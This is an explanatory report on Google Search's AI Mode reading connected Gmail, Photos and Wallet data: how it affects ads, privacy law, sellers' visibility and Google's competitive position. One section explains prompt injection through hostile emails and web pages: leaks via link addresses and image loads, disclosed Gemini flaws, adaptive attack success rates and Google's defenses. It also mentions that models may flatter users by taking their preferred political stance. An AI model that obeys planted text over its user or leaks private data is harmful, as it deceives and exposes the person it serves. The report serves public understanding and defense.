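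Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the magazine that email reveals travel plans, purchases and life events, which often predict people's behavior better than their browsing does. He gave no figures, but the claim is believable, since someone with a hotel confirmation is going to that city, while someone searching for hotels there may just be curious.

### What advertisers can't see or target

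Advertisers don't get access to anyone's inbox or photo library. Sood adds that Google says it doesn't give them personally identifying details, such as a name or email address, without the person's permission. In Maya's case, Google would choose the ad, and the restaurant wouldn't see her booking. The restaurant might still guess that she was visiting if she clicked on an ad meant for travelers, as it could with any targeted ad.

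Google also says it doesn't personalize ads based on sensitive subjects such as health, religion, race and sexual orientation. Under this rule, the medical scan that Maya's sister mentioned in her email shouldn't lead to ads for clinics.

The rule is harder to apply when a detail is only indirectly about health. If Maya books a hotel next to a hospital to be with her sister, Google could treat the hotel's address as ordinary travel information and show her ads for nearby restaurants, which would be harmless and probably useful. But several bookings near the same cancer center reveal something about a family's health even if no email names an illness, and Google's systems would have to detect that before excluding it.

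It's also unclear how the rules apply to the newer connections. The sentence in the privacy policy covers Drive, Gmail and Photos, but not Calendar or Wallet, which people can now also connect to AI Mode. The short list of sensitive examples doesn't include card spending either. Anyone who would object to ads based on their spending may want to look for a specific answer from Google before connecting Wallet.

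### Does disconnecting the apps stop it?

Press reports disagree about this. Sattelberg (2026) writes in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that people can't opt out by disabling Personal Intelligence. TechSpot, Sood and Shah tell readers to disconnect Gmail and Photos if they don't want Google to use them for ads.

Google's pages mostly support the second group. The exception in the privacy policy applies only when someone makes their data available to a service such as Search. Once Maya disconnects Gmail, Search can't take anything new from it, so the old promise covers her future emails again.

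Disconnecting the apps doesn't remove the information Search already has, which stays in Search Services History. According to the prompt Shah saw when disconnecting them, Google can still use existing data for ads. To end this use as far as she can, Maya has to disconnect the apps and then delete the history. Sattelberg is therefore right that switching the feature off isn't enough, but wrong if he means that it has no effect.

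Searching with a picture can also affect the ads people see, even if they have never connected Photos. Google warns that if a person shares a photo with Google Lens, its image search tool, the results may become part of their Search history, which Google may use for ads.

The Gemini app has a different rule. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that people's chats "are not being used to show you ads" and that Google will tell them clearly if this changes. *Google 隱私權政策裡 Gmail 與相簿資料的廣告例外* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net article, notes that the privacy policy names Search, not Gemini, as the service that processes connected data for ads. Ghedin's claim that sharing anything with Gemini makes it "fair game for ad personalization" is too broad.

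The separation isn't complete, however. Google says other services may keep and use what they receive from the Gemini app under their own policies, so a detail that Gemini passes to another service could fall under looser rules. The planned connection between Gemini and AI Mode raises the same problem. If AI Mode can read what someone told Gemini, Google will need to say whether Search's advertising rule applies to that information.

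### The controls and what they cost

To disconnect the apps, a person opens their Google Account and selects "Data & privacy", "Personalization settings", and "Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services". Under "Additional Personal Intelligence", they choose "Connected Content Apps" and disconnect Google Workspace and Google Photos. This screen is hard to find by chance. Ghedin, a technology writer, looked for it and couldn't find it, though he suspected this was because everything was already off in his account.

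| Control | Effect on ads | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect Workspace and Photos from Search | Search gets no new information from them | AI Mode stops using emails and photos in its answers |
| Delete Search Services History | Removes saved exchanges that could still shape ads | The person loses their past searches and AI Mode conversations |
| Turn off Personalized Recommendations | Should have the same effect as disconnecting, because connected apps require this setting | Results become less personal in Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights and Hotels |
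| Turn off ad personalization in My Ad Center | Google stops tailoring ads to the person | Ads may be less relevant |
| Ask personal questions in the Gemini app instead | Google doesn't use the chats for ads | The person has to use a second product, with its own training and review rules |

The main drawback of opting out is that it limits Personal Intelligence, as Mehrotra (2026) notes in the headline of *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads*. None of these settings is a simple switch that lets Search use email for answers but not for ads.

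My Ad Center, the closest option, is separate from the app connections, so Maya could turn off personalized ads there and still get dinner suggestions near her hotel. This looks like the best choice for someone who likes the feature but dislikes personalized ads.

Turning off ad personalization may not stop every ad that depends on Maya's email. Google says ads will reflect "the context of the response" as well as the person's interests. If AI Mode's answer is about restaurants near Maya's hotel, Google could match an ad to that answer without using any profile of her, and could call the ad contextual instead of personalized. But she would see an ad for a restaurant in that neighborhood only because AI Mode had read her booking. Google's published rules don't make clear whether turning off ad personalization would prevent this.

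### Privacy groups, regulators and the law

The clearest criticism from a privacy group came before Google changed its policy. Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, told Fast Company Middle East it was "unacceptable" that a journalist had to ask Google how the new feature related to ad targeting. Google has since answered part of that question in its policy and help page, but probably not in the way Cohen hoped.

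The anoni.net community looked for public responses to the October change from advocacy groups and data protection authorities. As of November 1, it had found statements only from Google and the press. Two weeks is a short time for a regulator, so the lack of a response is weak evidence about whether one will act.

The best-known rule on reusing data is in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the original and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, and the possible consequences for the person. A company can also ask for consent to the new purpose, but the consent must be specific.

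Google could argue that an ad for a restaurant is closely linked to a request for restaurants, and that people who connect Gmail have agreed to personalization. The argument is much weaker for people who connected before October 16, because Google told them in its policy at the time that it wouldn't use their email this way. It is also weaker for an ad that appears weeks later in a different service. In any case, the GDPR gives people a right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and a company has to stop when they do.

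If the GDPR applies to Maya's sister, she has rights under it too. Google says in its notice for the Gemini app that it has a legitimate interest in processing data about other people when a user asks for something like a summary of a contact's email. That explains why Google may read the sister's message to answer Maya, but the justification doesn't extend to advertising, and the notice doesn't cover Search.

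Laws in Asia, where the feature is widely available, focus more on people's right to refuse. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* notes that companies in Taiwan must stop marketing with someone's personal data once that person objects, and must offer a way to object the first time they use the data for marketing. Mainland China requires automated marketing to include either an option that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse, but Google doesn't list mainland China among the places where people can connect their apps.

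South Korea's privacy regulator proposed a different test in January 2024. Advertisers would need consent to process data about people's online behavior only if they identified those people. Google ties Search Services History to a signed-in account, which seems to count as identification. But the anoni.net community couldn't confirm that the final guidelines had taken effect, and didn't examine how any of these rules would apply to Google.

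European regulators may have less reason to act for now, because it is unclear whether people in the EU can connect Gmail to AI Mode.

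## Can a hostile email or web page exploit the connection?

A hostile email or web page probably can exploit the connection, although nobody appears to have shown this publicly in AI Mode. A stranger can send an email that AI Mode later reads, and Google's rules on using connected data for training and advertising don't prevent that. In 2025 and January 2026, security companies reported that planted text could make Google's Gemini assistants leak private information. Google fixed those flaws, and its newer models resist such attacks much better, but its own researchers recently attacked one of its strongest models successfully in about a third of their test scenarios.

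### How a model mistakes an email for an order

In prompt injection, a model mistakes text planted in an email, file or web page for an instruction. A language model takes in the user's question, the retrieved emails and the web results as one sequence of tokens. Developers train it to follow the user's instructions and treat the rest as information. But the model learns this distinction from examples, and nothing in the sequence enforces it.

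Suppose Maya asks AI Mode about her hotel, and a stranger has sent her an email that looks like a notice from the hotel but also contains instructions for the model. If the model follows them, the stranger has influenced her answer, even if she never opened the email.

A hostile email first has to get past Gmail's filters, which block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). The retrieval engine then has to select the stranger's email from the thousands in Maya's inbox. A web page doesn't face the spam filter, but it has to appear in AI Mode's search results.

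### What a read-only connection prevents

To steal information through a hostile email or web page, an attacker needs a model with access to private data, a way to get text into the model's input, and a way to get the data out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, explains that the tools Gemini uses to work with a user's data sometimes also bring in text from untrusted sources, which can meet the first two requirements.

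Once someone connects Gmail, AI Mode can read both private data and text written by strangers, because anyone can send email to a private inbox. It's harder to say whether AI Mode also gives an attacker a way to get the private data out. The connections to Gmail, Photos and Wallet only supply background for answers, so a hostile email shouldn't be able to make AI Mode forward the user's messages or spend their money through them.

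Private details can still leak in less obvious ways. A link in an answer can include them in its address, which sends them to the site's owner when Maya clicks. If AI Mode contacted an attacker's site directly while preparing an answer, the request could carry the details without a click. If it read only Google's stored copy of the page, the attacker would receive nothing. Google's descriptions of AI Mode don't make clear which it does. Some people have also linked services such as Instacart, where AI Mode can make changes as well as read information.

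An attacker who only wants to mislead Maya doesn't need a way to get her data out. The fake hotel notice could lead AI Mode to give her the wrong phone number, and she might call it and read out her card details. The researcher Marco Figueroa demonstrated something similar in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* reports that Gemini for Workspace, while summarizing an email, displayed a phishing message that the sender had hidden there. The attack only required Gemini to repeat the message where people expect Google's own words, not to send or delete anything.

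A restaurant could also plant text on its website to push itself up AI Mode's list. Maya would probably notice a suspicious phone number sooner than a mediocre restaurant in third place. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, argues that standard evaluations measure whether an attack works but not whether the user could notice it.

Planted text can manipulate an AI agent without containing a command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compares attacks that try to change an agent's goal with attacks that try to change something else it believes. Without defenses, attacks on the goal succeeded 15.0% of the time, while three of the other kinds succeeded between 18.6% and 21.2% of the time. A false statement about a hotel's address could therefore be more dangerous than an order to ignore the user, and it would look more like ordinary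 email.

*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man passed as an NFL player using Google AI Overviews manipulated with false information on the web. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. The case didn't involve AI Mode or anyone's inbox, but it illustrates how people could lose money by trusting a false answer in Google Search.

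### Flaws that researchers found in Gemini

The disclosed flaw closest to AI Mode's personalization affected a version of Gemini that tailored its answers to a person's past searches. It was one of three weaknesses in Gemini products that the security company Tenable described in *The Trifecta* in September 2025. A malicious website could add entries to a visitor's search history, and Gemini could later treat them as instructions. This put at risk the visitor's location and "saved information", the facts Gemini remembers about them. A second flaw, in Gemini's browsing tool, could send the same information to an attacker without showing the user a suspicious link.

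Google rolled back the vulnerable personalization model and blocked the leak through the browsing tool. SecurityWeek, citing Tenable, reports that Google patched all three flaws. The first flaw is still instructive because it let a stranger add entries to a person's search history, which people tend to think of as a record of what they did themselves.

Another company, Miggo, found that a calendar invitation could make Gemini reveal a person's private meetings. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Gemini put summaries of the meetings into a new calendar event, from which the attacker could obtain them. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) called the flaw "now-mitigated" on January 19, three days before AI Mode connected to Gmail. The attack depended on Gemini's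 ability to create events, so it would not have worked through a connection that could only read Calendar.

The most serious of the three email cases was GeminiJack, a flaw that Noma Security found in Gemini Enterprise, the version of Gemini for businesses. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) says it let attackers take company data from Gmail, Calendar and Docs without the victim clicking anything. SC Media reports that Noma told Google about the flaw in June 2025 and that the two companies resolved it by November. As part of the fix, Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

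GeminiJack sent out the stolen data when the victim's browser tried to load an image. The month Noma reported it, Google announced that the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace would not load images from outside addresses, to stop such leaks. Evidently the protection didn't cover every product built on Gemini.

None of these flaws was in AI Mode, and there seems to be no public report of a flaw there that exposed connected data. This is only mildly reassuring, because AI Mode has had access to Gmail for less than a year, and Google, which pays researchers to report flaws, may fix them before anyone writes about them.

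### Google's layers of defense

Google's main descriptions of its defenses against prompt injection cover Workspace and the Gemini app, and it hasn't published an equivalent for AI Mode. For Personal Intelligence, Venkatachary's paper says only that Google has "done work to increase resistance to prompt injections". AI Mode uses Gemini models, so it should benefit from their training, but it's unclear how many of the other protections it shares.

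Several of the defenses deal with the planted text. Separate machine learning models called classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove any items that contain them before Gemini uses the material. Google also surrounds what remains with reminders to stick to the user's task, and it trains Gemini to ignore planted instructions by showing it many realistic attacks with the correct responses. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this training, which it calls "model hardening", significantly lowered attacks' success rate but says that no model is completely immune.

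Other defenses are meant to limit the harm if planted text gets through. Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers, does not load outside images, and may require the user to confirm a risky action such as deleting a calendar event. When it blocks an attack, it can show a notice explaining what happened.

Asking the user to confirm an action can fail too. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* describes two studies by the security company SafeBreach, one that attacked Gemini through calendar invitations and another that used ordinary text messages. In the second, the researchers got Gemini to treat a user's harmless reply as consent to something else. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk in mid-November by improving its classifiers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026).

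Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Google collects new attacks from its own testers and outside researchers, generates variations, and retrains its defenses on them. It can also block an urgent threat by changing settings, without waiting for retraining. To check whether a defense works, Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without it. Gavish gives no figures from these tests, though they would help a user judge the risk.

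### How well the defenses hold

A defense that does well against a fixed list of attacks can still fail against someone who keeps changing the wording. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference on a small open model. Across the defenses it tested, the best fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and attacks that adapted to the defense succeeded 41.8% of the time.

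The strongest recent evidence about Gemini comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) created 100 scenarios in which a model handles a routine request and encounters planted text meant to make it do something unrelated. In one, the user is booking a tutor and the planted text is meant to make the model record someone's blood pressure. Sixteen AI agents wrote the planted text, shared notes on what had worked, and tried again, up to 320 times per scenario. The table shows how often each model resisted every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack.

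| Gemini model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted the full attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |

The progress is large and recent. The last three of these models reached AI Mode only between August and October. The test didn't include AI Mode's default model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

These percentages don't measure the chance that a hostile email will fool AI Mode. In the tests, Google's protections outside the model were off, and the attacking agents could see how close each attempt came. A stranger who emails Maya can't see her answers, although they could practice on their own account. The actions were also harmless, and a model might be more suspicious of an order to reveal a password.

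Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, and was vulnerable mainly to a copy of itself. If that pattern continues, a model that is safe when Google releases it will become less safe as attackers get access to better models.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with the outside protections turned on. Their attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, while a publicly available attack succeeded in 2. This is the closest published measurement to the conditions in a real Google product, although the model is old and the attacker wasn't the strongest.

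Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in which people tried to fool leading models with planted instructions, and often succeeded. By fall 2026, attacks reused from the competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, though new attacks written for a particular model might work more often.

Some researchers trust fixed rules outside the model more, because clever wording can't override them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better. But in *Beyond Instruction Override*, Progent cut the rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the attacks made the agent use a permitted tool with the wrong details.

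That second kind of attack is more relevant to AI Mode. A rule against sending email protects Maya's inbox, but it can't keep an undeserving restaurant off her list. A stricter design called CaMeL let through only 1.3% of attacks in the same study, but it completed just 13.3% of ordinary tasks, too few for most people to accept in a search engine.

Maya can protect herself from the most expensive mistakes by getting phone numbers and payment instructions from the hotel's own website. A Gmail icon beside an answer shows that the information came from her inbox, not that the hotel sent it.

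### An unlocked phone

If Maya's apps are connected, someone who picks up her unlocked phone can search her email without any of these techniques, just by asking AI Mode a plain question. They could ask where she is staying next week, or whether she has been in touch with a divorce lawyer. Encryption doesn't help, because Google treats the request as coming from Maya.

The same person could open Gmail, so the connection gives them little new access and mainly saves them time. Skimming the subject lines of 50,000 emails at two seconds each would take about 28 hours, and Gmail's search box works best for someone who can guess the right words. AI Mode can search by meaning and combine what it finds with photos, appointments and card spending, so a few minutes alone with the phone could be enough to find what they want.

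The risk is therefore greatest from people who often have those few minutes and know what to ask, such as a partner, relative or roommate. A child who asks about weekend plans on a shared tablet might also find out about a surprise party without meaning to.

Venkatachary describes no extra password or fingerprint check before the system searches connected apps. The questions may show up in Maya's Search Services History, but whoever asked them could delete them before returning the phone. That person could also read her earlier conversations there, even if she had since disconnected Gmail. A short screen-lock timer and a separate profile on any shared computer would protect her from this kind of access better than Google's defenses against prompt injection.

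## What happens to websites and sellers when each person gets a different answer?

AI Mode may recommend a shop to one person and leave it out when someone else asks the same question, and the shop's owner usually can't find out why. It's unknown how often connected apps cause this, because nobody appears to have published a test comparing AI Mode's answers for people with different inboxes. Researchers have measured how much ordinary Google results differed between people, and how much AI Mode's answers change when someone repeats a question.

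### Two people shop for a coat

Suppose Maya and Leo both live in Chicago, have connected Gmail to AI Mode, and ask it at the same moment which winter coat to buy. Maya has three receipts from an outdoor brand called Norwick, while Leo has no clothing receipts. The brands are fictional, and the table shows only one way the answers could differ.

| | Maya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Found in Gmail | Three Norwick receipts | Nothing about clothes |
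| Searches | "Norwick winter coats", "Norwick parka review", "warm coats Chicago" | "best winter coats", "warm coats Chicago", "winter coat reviews" |
| Sources | Norwick's website, a review of its parkas, one buying guide | Three buying guides and a forum thread |
| Recommendations | Two Norwick coats and one from a larger rival | Coats from three big brands and one from Tarn, a small company |

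Maya's answer starts to differ from the other person's when AI Mode splits her question into searches, because two of those searches include Norwick's name. If AI Mode used the receipts only after searching, both answers would draw on similar sources and differ only in their recommendations.

Tarn's coat is as warm as Norwick's and costs $60 less, but Maya never hears of it. If Leo clicks the link, Tarn can see that a visitor came from Google, but it can't see Maya's question, her receipts, or the answer that left Tarn out. If Tarn's owner asks AI Mode the same question, she may get a third answer, based on an inbox full of emails about Tarn.

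Buying an ad wouldn't fully solve the problem, because connected data can also shape the ads in AI Mode, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

### How much results differed in 2012

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues had 200 people in the US run 80 Google searches each while signed in to their own accounts. Two new accounts with almost no history ran each query at the same time. These two accounts sometimes got different results from each other, so the researchers treated those differences as noise. After allowing for it, they attributed differences in 11.7% of results to personalization.

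Results near the top of the page differed less than those near the bottom. Searches for companies and political subjects, such as "gap" and "human rights", varied the most, often because people saw results for their own area. Factual and health questions, such as "what is gout", varied the least. Personalization may have been higher than the study measured, because Google disabled some of it on the unencrypted connection the study used.

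To find the causes, the researchers created accounts that differed in only one respect and ran 120 queries from each every day for a week. Only location and being signed in had a measurable effect. Signing in mostly changed the order of the links, and first pages from different states typically differed by one result. Age, gender, past searches and past clicks made no measurable difference, although a search could affect another within the next ten minutes.

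A week is a short time to build up a search history, and the study is now 14 years old. But it suggests that a shop owner who checked her own ranking at the time got a fairly good idea of what others in her area saw.

### AI Mode's answers change on their own

That is much less true of AI Mode, even without connected apps. Studies of AI search often measure how similar two answers are by dividing the number of sources they share by the number of distinct sources in the two combined. Two answers with ten sources each, five of them shared, would score 5/15, or 0.33.

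*Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) asked AI Mode and three other AI search tools 32 questions in German, on subjects such as sporting goods and telecommunications. It repeated each question up to ten times and compared answers given within 24 hours of each other. About half of AI Mode's sources changed from one answer to the next, a score of 0.32. AI Mode scored 0.38 for the brands it named, the lowest of the four tools.

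Connected apps can't explain these changes, because Google still offered them only in the US when the researchers ran the tests in March. News and new web pages probably don't explain most of the changes either, because across the four tools, answers from the same day differed about as much as answers from consecutive days.

AI Overviews are unstable too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the overviews that the same query produced on two different days. The text was identical in 0.06% of comparisons, and the set of cited pages in 0.24%. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that AI Overviews were less consistent than ordinary Google results across two runs of the same query.

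AI search can give similar advice even when its sources change. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found that repeating a query on Reddit's AI search often brought up substantially different sources, even when the wording of the answers stayed similar. The reader may not notice the change, but a website that drops out of the sources loses its chance of a click.

Product recommendations change as well. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 real shopping questions three times each without signing in. The recommended products scored 0.42 for similarity in AI Overviews and 0.29 in the Gemini app. The real overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

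The closest evidence on differences between users is about location. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 300 questions to Gemini through internet connections in different places. Gemini's sources changed from country to country, even for questions such as "best robot vacuum", but differed between New York and Los Angeles by no more than the usual noise. The study used a small Gemini model through Google's developer interface, so AI Mode may behave differently.

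Maya and Leo would therefore probably get different answers even if AI Mode had ignored both inboxes. They would have to ask many times to show that the receipts affected the answers.

### Familiar brands or small sellers that fit

Soon after the launch, the business site Founded raised the possibility that personalization may favor brands a person already buys from. The first hands-on examples are consistent with this. In *The Power of Personal Intelligence in Gemini and AI Mode*, the search consultant Glenn Gabe asked AI Mode to plan a day in Princeton, and the plan included some of his favorite restaurants. But he had asked for suggestions based on what it knew about him, so this doesn't show what AI Mode does with an ordinary question.

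New companies also have a disadvantage unrelated to users' email, because language models can rank unfamiliar names lower. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested how four language models, including a Gemini model, ranked five product pages. Replacing only the real brand and product names on one page with invented ones lowered its rank by 0.44 places on average, apparently because the models rank names they recognize from training higher.

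Others think AI search helps specialists. In Unscripted SEO's *Matt Goren*, Matt Goren claims that ChatGPT never recommends Starbucks to someone asking for a town's best coffee shop. "Never" is hard to believe, and Goren sells a service for making businesses visible in AI search. But there is some support for his broader argument that small businesses can do well on long, specific questions.

In a separate test, Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from GPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Some questions began with a short description of the buyer's life stage, experience and attitude to price. Without a description, a brand that people searched for ten times as often as another appeared in 0.98 more answers per hundred. When the description was of a buyer who wanted to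 spend as little as possible, that advantage fell to 0.80. The descriptions also led the models to include words about price in their web searches far more often.

Location can have a similar effect. When Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT a US city and asked for nearby businesses, 96% of those it recommended appeared in only one of the 15 cities they tested. For credit unions in Boise, it named local institutions such as Idaho Central.

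Both views may be right, because they rely on different kinds of personal information. A budget or a city describes what someone needs, and a small seller may meet that need better than a famous one, whereas a receipt names a company the person has already bought from. AI Mode would have a reason to consider Tarn if it learned from Maya's email that she is going somewhere very cold, but finding three past purchases from Norwick would give it a reason not to look at other sellers.

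A receipt can also help a small company. Someone who bought a Tarn coat five years ago might see Tarn again when the model would otherwise have chosen bigger brands. Personalization could help small sellers keep customers but make it harder to win new ones. None of these studies used connected apps, so this is a guess.

### Rankings, visibility and traffic

Companies that want to appear in Google results often pay for rank tracking, software that runs the same searches regularly and records where a website appears. Gabe writes that there is "no way" for such tools to capture answers based on a person's connected data. Search Engine Land's *Google brings Personal Intelligence to AI Mode in Google Search* also predicts that tracking which websites different searchers see will become "harder and harder". Semrush, which sells tracking tools, owns Search Engine Land.

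Ordinary search rankings are easier to track than personalized answers. Search Engine Journal writes that the data people connect to Gemini changes its answers but not the standard rankings on the public web. A tracking tool can also measure what AI Mode shows people who haven't connected anything, if it repeats each query often enough. In ten tries, a shop that appears in 30% of answers would usually turn up between one and five times.

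The larger problem is that the tool's account may not resemble customers' accounts. Suppose Tarn appears in 30% of answers for people with no receipts from a rival in their inboxes, and in 10% for people who have such receipts. If the second group grows from a tenth of AI Mode's users to half, Tarn's true visibility falls from 28% to 20%, but a tool with an empty inbox would still report 30%.

Google is trying to get more people to connect their apps. *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in November that AI Mode was showing pop-ups inviting people to "Supercharge Search with Personal Intelligence".

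Website owners also can't see when AI search considers their page and rejects it. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used ChatGPT through OpenAI's interface for developers, its searches returned an average of 37 pages per question, and its answers cited about three. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the citations people see as a complete record of what the system retrieved. Tarn would see the same lack of visitors whether or not it had come close to being recommended.

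Google has told publishers little about the effect of connected apps. At the January launch, Search Engine Journal's *Google Launches Personal Intelligence In AI Mode* noted that Google had shared no data on how the feature affected citations or traffic. It added that some questions might no longer lead to a click on an outside website. According to Schulte and colleagues, companies that run language models offered no equivalent, as of April, of Google Search Console, the free tool that shows website owners how their pages perform in ordinary search.

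Publishers can ask Google not to use their pages for AI, but they may lose visibility if they do. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were significantly less likely to use websites that block Google's AI crawler, even though Google could still access the pages.

The search industry expects large changes. After the November announcement, Montti (2026) wrote in *Google's Expansion Of Personal Intelligence Will Change SEO* that the way Google is connecting its products could fundamentally change search engine optimization, the work of making websites rank well. Gabe advises site owners to try the feature themselves, build a brand and publish material that others cite, because tricks won't work on highly personalized answers.

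Monaco and colleagues' ranking test partly supports him. Rewriting a product page without changing its facts moved it by only 0.02 places, compared with 0.44 for the familiar name. But building a brand is slow and expensive, and a company like Tarn needs customers before it can have a well-known name.

### Checking AI Mode for bias from outside

Researchers who want to know whether AI Mode treats some sellers or users unfairly have the same problem as rank trackers. They can test AI Mode with fake accounts or recruit real people.

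*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) takes the first approach, using AI agents to operate accounts that each have an assigned age, city, education and political type. This makes it easy to change one trait and keep the others fixed, as Hannak and colleagues did. To test personalization based on connected apps, though, each fake person would also need years of believable emails and photos.

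*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) takes the second approach, asking people who use ChatGPT and Gemini to copy answers from their own accounts into a survey. These answers reflect real histories, but few people will want to give researchers answers based on their private email.

Testing models through developer interfaces is cheaper, but it isn't a good substitute for testing the apps themselves. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to the Gemini app and Google's developer interface a fraction of a second apart. On average, only 14.8% of the websites cited by either were cited by both.

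A more practical test might use AI Mode's "Try without personalization" option. Volunteers could ask a shopping question several times with their data and several times without it, then share only the brand names. If a brand's true rate of appearing in answers were 30% without personal data and 10% with it, researchers would need about 60 independent answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for one question, but covering thousands of products would take a large group of volunteers.

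### Do people lose a common set of results?

In a filter bubble, people see only what an algorithm predicts they want. Eli Pariser, whose book popularized the idea, gave the example of people searching for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution. Some got news about the protests, and others got links to travel agencies.

The evidence that Google's ordinary results create such bubbles is mixed. Political searches were among the most personalized in the 2012 audit. A 2018 study by DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that promises not to personalize results, argued that Google's personalization was perpetuating the filter bubble. Even small differences could matter. *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* cites research showing that biased rankings can influence how people vote.

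However, Hannak and colleagues found no effect from a person's past searches or clicks, which a filter bubble would normally depend on. People in different places see different local results, but that doesn't sort them by opinion. In response to DuckDuckGo, Google's Danny Sullivan said that personalization was very limited and that most differences came from things like location, language and timing. A Search Engine Land writer who compared normal and private searches also found no substantial difference in the results. The evidence for filter bubbles in ordinary search seems weaker than Pariser's example suggests.

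AI Mode could be worse in this respect because it writes one answer and can use far more personal information. In Gabe's test, the Gemini app chose news from his favorite publications. That is convenient for football scores, but on a disputed political question it could keep a reader from seeing other accounts. The answers may also take sides, as 33.4% of AI Overviews did in Grossman and colleagues' tests of sensitive questions. A model with access to the reader's views might take the stance the reader prefers, since personal data can make models more likely to agree with users. Nobody appears to have tested this in AI Mode.

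People using AI Mode already get different sources for the same question, even without personal data, because the results vary randomly. But random variation doesn't steer a person toward particular sources, and someone who asks several times will see a wider range of websites. A preference for one newspaper would tilt every answer toward that newspaper.

People may also still share more sources than the variation suggests. Of the four tools Schulte and colleagues tested, AI Mode concentrated its citations the most, giving a large share to a few websites. This could help preserve some common ground, although it is bad for the websites outside that group. The study covered consumer questions, not news.

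When shoppers see different lists of coats, it does little harm to anyone except the sellers. Different answers matter more when people are trying to establish what happened at a protest or what a candidate said. If two people turned off personalization for one answer, their inboxes would no longer affect what they saw, but AI Mode would probably still give them different sources.

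## Is Search becoming a personal assistant, and does that favor Google?

Search is becoming more like a personal assistant, although in early December 2026 it still does little until someone asks. The change favors Google because it already stores many people's email, photos and search history. Its advantage in email is limited, because ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can also read a Gmail inbox with the owner's permission. It is harder for rivals to access a person's Google Photos library or past searches.

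### From a query to a person's plans

A traditional search engine ranks pages for the words in a query. AI Mode can also use a person's plans to answer. For example, it can find Maya's hotel in her Gmail and recommend a restaurant nearby. In January, Google compared this to having "a personal shopper who already knows your itinerary".

A human assistant might also notice that Maya had a free evening, suggest a restaurant before she asked, and book the table. Google wants Search to do this kind of work too. In April, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the future of search as an "agent manager" that helps people complete tasks, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, often while the user does something else.

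Bloomberg Law's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026) presented the January launch as an attempt to stay ahead of companies like OpenAI. PPC Land disagrees with observers who call Google's AI work in Search a panicked response to OpenAI, and sees it as the result of a long technical plan. Both could be right, since a company can work on something for years and release it when a rival makes it urgent.

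### How many people use AI Mode

| Date | What Google reported |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | More than 75 million daily users of AI Mode |
| May 19, 2026 | More than 1 billion monthly users of AI Mode and 2.5 billion of AI Overviews |
| July 22, 2026 | More than 1 billion monthly users of AI Mode, with no newer total |
| Late October 2026 | One in five AI Mode searches uses voice, images or documents |

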